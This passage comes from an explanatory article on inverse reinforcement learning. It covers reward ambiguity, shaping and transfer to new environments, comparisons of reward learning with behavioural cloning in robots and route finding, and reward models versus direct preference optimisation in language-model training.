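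The delivery robot's optimal behaviour showed only that the lobby penalty c is at least 0.9. If the robot is instead Boltzmann-rational with α = 1, it sometimes makes the wrong turn, and how often it does so determines c. It turns north from the mailroom in 73% of runs and makes the wrong turn in the other 27%. The log odds, ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99, equal the difference in value between the two moves. That difference is 7.29 − (8.1 − 0.9c), so c is 2.

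The calculation requires knowing α, because doubling all the rewards and halving α would give the same 73%. It also requires the mistakes to follow the assumed formula. No known formula describes people's mistakes, which creates a further ambiguity.

Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern when a judge compares stretches of behaviour instead of demonstrating any. A judge who never errs reveals only how the stretches rank by total reward. But if the judge errs more often when two stretches are close in total reward, the error rates determine the reward of every possible transition, with no ambiguity left even from shaping. This requires a known error formula and unlimited comparisons covering every possible pair.

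### When ambiguity does no harm

Two rewards that fit the same behaviour may be equally good for the purpose at hand. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. Write f(R) for the data that a reward function R would generate and g(R) for whatever the user wants to compute from it. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of reward functions,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

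An optimal demonstrator's policy is enough if the user wants an optimal policy for the same building, since every reward function that fits it has the same best moves. This assumes that the demonstrator sometimes takes each of the equally good moves. The assumption excludes the zero reward, under which all moves are equally good and the demonstrator would have to try them all. The same policy is not enough to predict a less reliable robot. Lobby penalties of 1 and 20 both fit the optimal robot, but a Boltzmann-rational robot with α = 1 would head for the lobby in 48% of runs if the penalty were 1 and practically never if it were 20.

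Skalse's (2025) thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes between using IRL to imitate somebody and using it to find out what they want. For imitation, the inferred reward needn't match what the demonstrator cares about as long as it helps the learner, but for finding out what they want, it has to match as closely as possible. Ambiguity is therefore a bigger problem for learning people's values than for building more capable agents. It still matters for capable agents, because the case for learning a reward was that it would still work in a new environment.

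### When the building changes

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. This leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged in any environment, as long as the reward depends on where each move leads, because the intermediate potentials cancel along every path. But if a learner assigns the shaped reward to a state and an action, γΦ(s′) is fixed to the state that action led to in the original environment. The reward can then favour the wrong behaviour in an environment where the same action leads elsewhere.

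If the potentials are the optimal values of the rooms (7.29 for the mailroom, 8.1 for the north corridor and 7 for the lobby), pushing the mailroom's north door earns 0.9 × 8.1 − 7.29 = 0, and pushing its lobby door earns 0.9 × 7 − 7.29 = −0.99. In every room, the best move earns 0 and the other earns a negative reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) calls such a reward *entangled* with the dynamics, and the simple version of the paper's method, AIRL, recovers exactly this kind of reward.

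This reward produces perfect behaviour in the old building. When the caretaker locks the north corridor, pushing at the locked door still earns 0 and taking the lobby door still earns −0.99, so the robot pushes at the locked door for ever. The true reward would send it through the lobby. The learner makes the same mistake as a clone, even though it has inferred a reward and planned with it.

This is why the final version of AIRL learns a reward that depends only on the current state. Such a reward can't vary with the next room, so it can contain a shaping term only if Φ is the same for all the rooms one step away. The mailroom opens onto the north corridor and the lobby, so these two must have equal potentials. The same holds for the mailroom and the east corridor (both reached from the north corridor), the north corridor and the office (both reached from the east corridor), and the mailroom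 and the office (both reached from the lobby). All five potentials must therefore be equal, and a constant potential subtracts the same amount from every route in any building. Fu and colleagues prove that, under conditions like those already given for AIRL, a state-only reward that explains the demonstrator gives the right policy under all dynamics, and that no other kind of reward can.

The theorem covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, so it doesn't apply if the robot's true reward also includes a penalty for the action of pushing a heavy door. The proof also assumes a demonstrator whose choices reveal how much better one move is than another. If the demonstrator is optimal instead, even a state-only reward that fits its behaviour can predict the wrong route when the building changes. Suppose the building gains another corridor room, so that the long route is worth 6.56. With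 a lobby penalty of 2, the lobby route is worth 6.3 and the robot still takes the corridors. With a penalty of 1, which fitted the earlier behaviour just as well, the lobby route is worth 7.2 and the robot goes through the lobby.

If the reward can depend on the next state, behaviour narrows down the reward function even less. Suppose the lobby door sticks one time in ten, and compare a reward of 0 for every push with a reward of 1 for getting through and −9 for finding the door stuck. Both average 0, so they produce the same behaviour. If the caretaker oils the door and it never sticks, the second reward averages 1. If damp makes it stick half the time, the average is −4. Skalse and colleagues prove that whatever new average rewards one chooses for the states and actions whose dynamics have changed, some reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly will produce them. They note that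 this result depends on rewards that vary with the next state.

### Watching in more than one environment

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds, according to whether an experiment could remove it. *Representational unidentifiability* comes from the choice of units and the fact that a constant reward fits any behaviour. No experiment can remove it, and they regard it as superficial. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when different rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any that the observer has used so far.

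They give the example of a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. This behaviour fits a reward at x alone, but it also fits an additional, smaller reward at a second square y, which the agent collects when y lies on a shortest path to x. In another maze the agent heads for y, and a further one shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. Choosing the most compact reward function after the first maze would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that only x is rewarding.

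An experimenter who could build any environment would need relatively few to estimate an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh's method first has the agent choose between pairs of states, with many pairs in each environment, and repeats this with the winners until only the best state is left. It finds the worst state in the same way. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds each time halves the range of possible rewards for each state. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 1%, this takes about 27 environments.

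Real experimenters can do less, so Amin and Singh also tested a version in which the experimenter can only move walls in a 10 by 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts got the reward of some square wrong by more than 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining possible reward functions as it could, the largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random.

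Outside a laboratory, nobody chooses environments to help the learner. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers an assistant that carries out a series of tasks for one person. Each task has a known reward, such as one for parking the car, and the person adds an unknown reward, the same in every task, for things like courtesy to pedestrians. The assistant proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, it surprises the person, who demonstrates what to do.

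Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true reward and acts on the reward at its centre. Each demonstration rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre, and the algorithm fits a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With d unknown weights, the number of surprises is at most

$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

even if an adversary picks the tasks and the series never ends. For ten weights between −1 and 1 and an ε of 0.1, this is about 1,065. The bound may be loose, but Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case the number must grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

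The assistant may never identify the reward. If the same task comes up every day, one demonstration is enough to perform it, and the remaining ambiguity about the reward does no harm. When the task changes, that ambiguity shows up as unexpected behaviour.

Far fewer environments are needed if a demonstrator's choices reveal how strong its preferences are. In the two-route example, a weight of −2.2 for the lobby alone fitted the data exactly as well as −1.1 for the lobby and +1.1 for each move. One new floor plan is enough to distinguish them. If a room is added to the corridors, so that the long route takes four moves instead of three, the robot still enters the lobby in one run out of ten with the first set of weights, but in about one out of 28 with the second.

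Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two agents share a reward but face sufficiently different dynamics, or discount the future at different rates, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. A second discount factor helps because it changes how much later rewards contribute to an action's value, and shaping obscures that contribution. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this result for experts who differ in these ways. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

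*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how to choose environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. The learner has a list of possible dynamics and picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain. After a warm-up that goes through the whole list, its worst loss on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the list's length. In an environment that isn't on the list, there is a second error that more demonstrations cannot reduce, because it comes from parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals.

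The researchers tested this in random environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 environments that the learner had never seen. The ten were either all about equally different from one another or a mixture of similar and isolated ones. The losses, multiplied by 100, were as follows:

| Source of the demonstrations | Equally different | Mixed |
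|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen for information, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, learning a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, behavioural cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Inferring a reward did worse than copying the behaviour when the demonstrations came from only one environment, and did better only when they came from several. In a separate test, the learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was better than any other. These environments were small, and the list of features and the demonstrator's reliability were known, so the results are weak evidence about harder tasks.

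A learner that has only one environment can instead fill in the missing numbers by assumption. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to choose one of the compatible rewards, and studies how accurately a learner can reconstruct it from limited data. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy, for example by assuming that a particular action always earns zero. The usual method then estimates the reward and plans with it in the new environment, so any error in the estimate carries over into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, and prove that small errors from the first then largely cancel out. A simulation of sepsis treatment also favoured their method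 over the usual one. But their method relies on the assumed averages being correct. If the reference action is really worth more in some states than in others, the transferred reward will be wrong however precisely the learner estimates it.

### Fitting the demonstrator but failing the task

Many methods deal with the ambiguity by choosing the reward under which the demonstrator beats other policies by the widest margin. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that this margin measures agreement with the data rather than with the task the user cares about. They define a task partly by which policies are acceptable, and call a reward *task-aligned* if it scores every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

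Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, give an example in which the reward function that best fits the demonstrations produces a policy that fails the task. An agent has to reach each of two states, A and B, with a probability of at least 0.5 within five steps. Only its first choice between two actions matters, and it succeeds if it picks the second action with a probability between 0.5 and 0.70. The learner considers reward functions that assign ω to state A and 1 − ω to state B. Given the demonstrations, maximum entropy IRL ranks ω = 1 highest, which rewards A alone. The best policy for that reward function always picks the second action, reaches B with a probability below 0.25 and fails. A weighted sum lets extra visits to A make up for missing B, but the task sets a separate minimum for each state.

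Zhou and Li propose keeping every reward whose IRL score is above some threshold and training a policy to minimise its largest regret under any of them. (Regret is the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one.) In the example, the top score is about 2.8 and the method succeeds with any threshold below 1.1, so it has to include some rewards that fit the demonstrations much less well. The threshold must be low enough to admit a task-aligned reward, yet high enough that one policy can do well under every reward it admits. The demonstrations don't determine where that threshold is. They suggest starting with a strict threshold and relaxing it according to how well the trained policy performs, which requires somebody who can recognise success.

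## Do agents that learn the reward outperform agents that copy the behaviour?

An engineer who only wants a capable robot can ignore much of the ambiguity in its reward and judge a method by how well the robot performs. The case for learning a reward then rests on three claims: an agent that learns the reward needs fewer demonstrations than one that copies the behaviour, it still performs well when conditions change, and it can outperform its teacher. There is evidence on all three, but few of the best-known results directly compare the two kinds of agent.

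### How a clone's mistakes add up

When a program that learned to drive by copying a demonstrator makes a mistake, it changes the situation it faces next, whereas a program that labels photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next. If the driving program steers slightly wrong, it is closer to the verge a moment later. If the demonstrator never drifted, the recordings contain no example of steering back, so the program is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it still further from its training data.

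Suppose a clone has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step while it is on the demonstrator's path, and gets every later step wrong after its first mistake. The expected number of mistakes over T steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)$$

The average number of mistakes is about 0.5 over ten steps and 37 over 100 steps, so a task ten times as long leads to about 70 times as many mistakes. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

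*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general limit on how much worse a clone can do than its demonstrator. If the clone errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator meets, and no step can cost more than 1, its extra cost over T steps is at most T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that limit is 100, which guarantees nothing because 100 steps can't cost more than that anyway. The paper also cites a milder example, in which a mistake throws the clone off until a second mistake cancels it. The same error rate then leads to about 29 mistakes.

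Their remedy is an interactive method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert records the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. If it still errs with probability ε in those situations, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 3, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most 3. But if one mistake can send the car off a bridge, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for cloning. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a kart in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

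DAgger prevents mistakes from compounding without learning a reward. A learner that has a reward can deal with drift by planning from wherever it is, including the verge of the road. Both methods need something that plain cloning doesn't. DAgger needs an expert on call, and planning with a reward needs a model of the dynamics or a chance to practise.

### When cloning avoids the problem

The quadratic limit takes the clone's error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask instead how much a clone loses after a given number of demonstrations, and get a much better answer. For a deterministic demonstrator, the loss is at most of the order of

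$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies that the learner considers, and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The length of the run doesn't appear. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to the length, not to its square.

Long demonstrations contain more evidence about whether a candidate policy matches the demonstrator. If a policy disagrees with the demonstrator at 1% of steps, spread evenly, it will disagree at least once in 63% of 100-step runs. Three such demonstrations are enough to detect a disagreement with 95% probability, whereas a ten-step task would require about 30. If the disagreements all fall in a few unusual runs, they are harder to detect, but the policy also does harm only in those runs.

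The result holds only if the learner considers the demonstrator's policy among its options and uses one policy throughout the run. If it fits a separate policy for each step, what it learns at one step doesn't help at the next, and the quadratic growth returns. It can also return if the demonstrator acts partly at random, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated walker and an Atari game, using demonstrators trained by reinforcement learning. After adjusting for the larger rewards available in longer runs, they found that the clone's loss didn't grow with the length of the run.

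Their first condition is the hardest to meet outside a simulator. A human driver may react to a sound that the car's sensors don't record, in which case no policy based on those sensors can reproduce the driving exactly. Foster and colleagues accept that cloned policies are probably unstable in practice and that interactive methods probably help, but argue that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

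In their formula, log |Π| is, up to a constant factor, the number of bits needed to pick out one policy from Π. A compact reward could therefore reduce the number of demonstrations needed by narrowing the choice of policies, as in the maze example.

### Fewer demonstrations

The best-known evidence for this saving is Abbeel and Ng's experiment on a 128 by 128 grid, in which moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. They compared their method with three kinds of cloning. One copied the demonstrator's action in any cell where it had seen one and otherwise moved at random. The other two used a single rule for each 16 by 16 block of cells, either the demonstrator's most frequent action there or a random choice that matched the demonstrator's frequencies. They varied the number of demonstrations from one to 100,000 and averaged the results over 20 grids. Their method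 came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations, while the first clone needed far more. The clones that used one rule per block never reached that level, because good routes require different moves within a block.

The test favoured IRL because the learner knew the dynamics and its features were exactly the blocks the true reward depended on. The clones had to choose from either an enormous set of policies or a small one that didn't include the right policy. The experiment shows how much it helps to have a small set of candidates that includes the right one, but a better-designed clone might have closed much of the gap.

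Abbeel and Ng's driving test did not include an agent that copied the behaviour, and the learned drivers could not be scored because nobody had written down a true reward for the five driving styles. The evidence is how closely the learned driver's habits matched the demonstrator's. After a two-minute demonstration of careful driving, the demonstrator's figure for the right-hand lane was 0.598 and the learned driver's was 0.604, where 1 would mean always being in that lane. After a two-minute demonstration of deliberately hitting other cars, the collision figures were 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learned driver. Replaying the recorded steering would not have worked, because the traffic was different in every run. However, a researcher looked through the policies the method produced and chose which one to keep.

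Newer experiments use stronger clones. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) compares its method with diffusion policies, a modern form of cloning in which a network starts from random movements and refines them step by step into ones like the demonstrator's. SAILOR adds a learned reward and a learned model of the dynamics, and uses them to search for better actions while it carries out the task. It did better than diffusion policies on a dozen manipulation tasks that rely on camera images, at all three amounts of data tested. The diffusion policies still did worse when given five to ten times as many demonstrations. This is better evidence than the grid because roboticists use this kind of clone. But SAILOR also practises in the environment, which offsets part of what it saves in demonstrations.

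### New destinations and unfamiliar ground

Route finding is a natural test of the claim about changed conditions, because each trip has its own destination and so its own MDP, while the reward weights stay the same. In a study of taxi drivers, Ziebart and colleagues fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Given a trip's start and destination, their model predicted a route that matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The prediction matched at least 90% of the distance in 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest route. Two other IRL methods also beat the fastest route, but by less.

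*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) extends the approach to a worldwide road network with 200 million states. Google's researchers trained on 110 million routes, using 1.4 years of graphics-processor time spread across many processors. They counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the driver's exactly. Their baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The learned reward raised the share of correct routes by a relative 15.9% for cars (from 42.8% to 49.6% worldwide) and 24.1% for two-wheelers.

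The researchers learned a reward instead of a policy because a policy would need either a far larger table or more computation for each route. A reward table needs one entry for each turn out of each road segment. A policy table also has to cover every destination, and 200 million segments make 4 × 10¹⁶ pairs of segment and destination. A neural network could store a policy in less space, but a server would have to run it at every junction of every requested route. Rewards can be computed once and stored, and a standard route search can then use them to find each route.

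Yet the most accurate reward was not compact. In nine cities where the researchers compared several types of reward, their own method gave the following results for cars:

| Reward | Parameters in worldwide version | Routes exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| Separate adjustment for each road segment | 360 million | 49.3% |
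| Network plus separate adjustments | about 360 million | 50.3% |

The compact reward achieved little more than a third of the total improvement. Much of the rest came from adjustments to individual roads, some of which correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the learned adjustment cancelled the penalty. Such an adjustment is useless on any other road. The learned rewards transfer well to new destinations within a region, but accuracy fell when the researchers used the reward from one region in another, which they attribute to local preferences.

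The two routing studies show that IRL works on real behaviour at a very large scale and that it beats sensible hand-written rules, but neither compared it with a cloned policy.

Other experiments tested the learner on new terrain. Ge's lecture slides on Abbeel and Ng's method describe a car that learned reward weights from a demonstration in one car park, then received the map of another and planned its own way through. A four-legged robot learned from about 20 labelled footholds on a simple board, then had to cross rougher ground and stairs. Both learners received a map of the new surroundings, so only the reward had to transfer. The rewards also used features that mean the same thing everywhere, such as the distance to an obstacle. Without such help, a learned reward can transfer badly. In the random environments described earlier, rewards learned in a single environment did worse in new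 ones than a clone did.

### Doing better than the teacher

Most IRL methods search for a reward under which the demonstrator appears nearly optimal, so a learner that maximises it tends to repeat the demonstrator's faults. To outperform the demonstrator, the learner needs some way to distinguish what the demonstrator was trying to do from what it actually did.

The Stanford helicopter, often cited as a success for IRL, flew with reward weights that its developers set by hand. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used a reward with 24 features, mostly squared errors in position, speed and orientation, and recorded a pilot to find the right weights. The IRL algorithm's intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly, so they instead raised or lowered the weights themselves for the features on which the helicopter differed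 most from the pilot. They describe this as following the philosophy of the algorithm but not its strict form. The helicopter flew very well. In one manoeuvre, a fast circle flown sideways with the tail towards the centre, it stayed within about 1.5 metres of the intended path on average over twelve circuits, whereas expert pilots can keep this up for one or two.

For harder manoeuvres, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, inferred the pilot's intended flight path. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept roughly the best five. Their algorithm treated each flight as a noisy copy of a single ideal flight, at times ahead of it and at times behind, and estimated the ideal flight that best explained them all. The pilot's errors differed between attempts, so they partly cancelled out. The researchers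 also added the kind of advice a novice pilot gets, such as keeping the helicopter in one place during a flip. The reward then penalised any departure from the inferred path, and a wide range of penalty weights worked.

The pilot agreed that the helicopter flew better than he had in his demonstrations. Repeated attempts to specify a path by hand had failed for one manoeuvre, the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail down. With the inferred path, the manoeuvre worked on the first attempt. This is strong evidence that a learner can outdo its teacher by inferring the teacher's intentions, but the algorithm inferred a path for one manoeuvre, not a reward that could be used for others.

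Averaging out errors only helps if the demonstrations are scattered around something good. If they are all poor, the learner needs to know which are worse. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network r to give higher-ranked runs a higher total reward. The modelled probability that run j is better than run i is

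$$P(j \text{ better than } i) = \frac{e^{\sum_{s \in j} r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s \in i} r(s)} + e^{\sum_{s \in j} r(s)}}$$

and training makes the observed ranking as probable as possible.

Suppose a simulated robot covers 10, 20 and 30 metres in three attempts of equal duration, and the reward is w per metre. With w = 0.1, the probability that the 20-metre run is better than the 10-metre run is 0.73. With w = 0.3, it is 0.95, so training increases w. For any positive w, the best policy is to run as far as possible, which may be well over 30 metres. A method that matched the demonstrator's features would aim for the average distance, 20 metres. The ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make all three runs equally good.

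However, a reward that rises up to 30 metres and falls beyond it would fit the ranking equally well. T-REX can extrapolate only if the network learns the simpler pattern, in which the reward keeps rising. Brown and colleagues attribute its success to the large number of comparisons. Their tests on simulated robots used 5,000 pairs of short excerpts from as few as nine demonstrations.

To get poor demonstrations of known quality, the researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, saved its policy at regular intervals, and gave T-REX runs from only the worst of these policies. A new agent trained by reinforcement learning on the inferred reward often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration, in both robot simulations and Atari games. It also beat the best existing imitation and IRL methods on many of the tasks. In the robot simulations, the researchers added a standard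 effort penalty to the learned reward, though this penalty alone didn't make the robots move forward.

The rankings in the robot tests came from the true reward, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. But T-REX still worked when many of the rankings were wrong, and when attempts were ranked only by the order in which a gradually improving learner produced them. Later in 2019, Brown, Goo and Scott Niekum introduced D-REX, which produces the ranking automatically. It clones the demonstrator, makes the clone act more and more randomly, and assumes that the noisier runs are worse. It then learns a reward from that ranking, as T-REX does. This works only if the demonstrator is clearly better than random, because otherwise adding noise doesn't make the behaviour worse.

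### Why robots mostly learn by copying

Despite these results, cloning is the usual way to train a robot. Many current robots use *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers train the vast majority of these models by imitation, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) calls cloning a dominant approach in robot manipulation and identifies the cost of collecting real-world data as its main bottleneck. In driving, Foster and colleagues trace imitation from the first neural-network driver in 1988 to state-of-the-art deep networks for self-driving cars.

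Learning a reward requires repeated planning, which takes a lot of computation. To reduce this computation, the Google Maps researchers merged road segments that offer no choice of turning. They also assumed that drivers weigh up alternatives for the first ten steps and then follow the best route, which made training 70% faster than with the maximum entropy method and the routes slightly more accurate. A robot hand folding a towel has no model as reliable as a road map, so it has to practise. According to the survey of vision-language-action models, this takes a vast number of attempts and could damage the robot or its surroundings.

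Learned rewards can also be wrong, as the helicopter's were, and a policy that maximises a wrong reward may exploit its errors. Some methods fail to produce a usable policy at all. Brown and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Aaron Tucker and others in which leading IRL methods failed on Atari games even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning.

Roboticists have found ways to reduce the clone's errors. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a comparison of six methods that learn from recorded data, on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks. Imitating human demonstrations was enough to solve tasks that the reinforcement learning methods could not. The survey concludes that when a clone fails, engineers should check the coverage of the data, the training choices and the conditions of use before blaming imitation itself. One training choice is how many movements to predict at once.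 A clone that predicts ten at a time makes ten decisions in a 100-step task, which leaves it fewer chances to drift.

### Cloning first, then improving with a reward

Cloning is the better choice when demonstrations are plentiful, cover the situations the robot will meet, and come from a demonstrator worth copying, especially if practice is dangerous and no good simulator exists. Learning a reward is more likely to be worth the extra effort when goals keep changing on a known map, as in route finding. It also has the advantage when demonstrations are scarce but the robot can practise easily, or when the teacher performs badly but somebody can rank the attempts.

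Many robot tasks fall between these cases. Companies can collect thousands of demonstrations, but not enough to make the robot reliable. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) notes that the quality of the demonstrations limits how well a clone can perform. Reinforcement learning can go further, but somebody usually has to engineer the reward by hand. Several recent systems therefore clone first and then train with a reward. The clone is already competent when it starts practising, so its attempts are safer and more informative than random ones.

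*π∗0.6* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that keeps learning after deployment. The model tries tasks on its own, and human operators step in to correct it, as in DAgger. It learns from both the corrections and a reward. It can fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

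*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) gives a direct before-and-after comparison. Its robot first predicts what success will look like and then acts. After cloning, the researchers improved it by reinforcement learning, using feedback from a learned model of the dynamics on whether its actions would lead to the outcome it had pictured. The table gives success rates on a real robot, along with those of π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that learned mainly by imitation:

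| Task | Cloned only | After reinforcement learning | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 22.0% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| Duck | 95.0% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| Push-T | 23.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% |
| Cup | 33.3% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Average | 43.4% | 75.1% | 61.4% |

Reinforcement learning helped in all four tasks. But π0.5 also did much better on average than the cloned version of the new robot, so a stronger clone could have achieved more than half of the improvement. The feedback measured whether the robot carried out its own plan. The researchers did not infer a reward from the demonstrators' choices, so the result supports training with a reward after cloning more than it supports IRL.

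## Is the reward still easier to learn than the policy in language models?

Developers train language models in the same two steps as some of the newest robots. They first train the model to copy text that people have written, then improve it with a reward. For most tasks nobody can write this reward down, so developers learn it from human judgements. They could instead train the model on the judgements directly, which takes less work. Whether learning a reward is worth the extra work depends on whether rewards are simpler than policies, as has long been claimed. Several of the original reasons for that claim don't apply to text.

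### What changes when the actions are words

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes text generation as an MDP. The state is the text so far, including the user's question. An action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The dynamics append that token to the text, so choosing "is" after "The color of the sky" gives "The color of the sky is". A discount factor below 1 would favour shorter answers. Developers know every part of this MDP except the reward.

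In the maze, the reward was short and portable because it left out the map. Text generation has no equivalent of the map, and the rule for adding a token never changes, so the reward loses that advantage. The reward model also has about as many parameters as the policy, because developers usually make it by copying the language model and replacing the last layer, which gives a probability for each possible next token, with one that outputs a single score.

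In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) also question whether the argument about compounding mistakes applies to language models. A robot can learn through practice to steer back onto the road, but a language model can't delete a token it has already written, so it is less clear what it would gain from practice.

### Two stages or one

The data are usually comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the two-stage method, a reward model r first learns to predict these choices. As in T-REX, the modelled probability that the person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference r(y₁) − r(y₂). In the second stage, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

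$$E_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from π_ref, the model as it was before this training, and β sets its strength. The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rearranges this last formula to express the reward of an answer as β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. The constant is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Substituting this expression into the difference d gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy alone. DPO then adjusts the policy to make the observed choices as probable as possible, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

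Suppose people prefer summary A to summary B 73% of the time, and the model currently writes B three times as often as A. The reward model learns to score A 1 point higher than B, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. With β = 0.5, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of A against B by e² = 7.4, so the model then writes A about 2.5 times as often as B. DPO adjusts the odds until its formula gives 73%, which also happens at about 2.5.

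### The same policy in theory, a better one in practice

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in general if training always finds the best solution and the reward model and DPO can represent equivalent sets of functions. That is, every reward function that the reward model can represent must correspond to a policy that DPO can represent, and vice versa. If training penalizes moving away from π_ref, the language model must also be able to represent the best policy. Fitting the reward model and running DPO are then the same search for the function that best explains the comparisons, and reinforcement learning only converts the resulting reward into a policy.

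Information theory also seems to count against the longer method. The reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons, so its scores on new text add no human judgement that the comparisons didn't already contain, and may lose some information.

Yet the two-stage method usually does better. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise forum posts, using sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The models first learned from about 117,000 example summaries and then from about 93,000 human comparisons. Both methods used DPO's training procedure and settings, and differed only in where the pairs came from. In the two-stage version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and the worst became a new pair for DPO.

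GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, and the two-stage version did better. Its lead stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers reduced the share of comparisons used. The same procedure also improved a model already trained with DPO, without new human data. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) likewise finds that DPO does consistently better when a separate preference model labels fresh samples.

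### Explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues doubt that a model learns more from feedback on its own writing, because that feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. Extra examples can still make a solution easier to find without adding new information, as extra digits do in a Sudoku that already has only one solution. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the number of posts on which the model practised, but the win rate barely rose.

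Other researchers have argued that plain DPO fails to keep the policy close enough to its starting point. This may be part of the explanation, but the difference remained in the Pythia experiments, where both versions had the same penalty.

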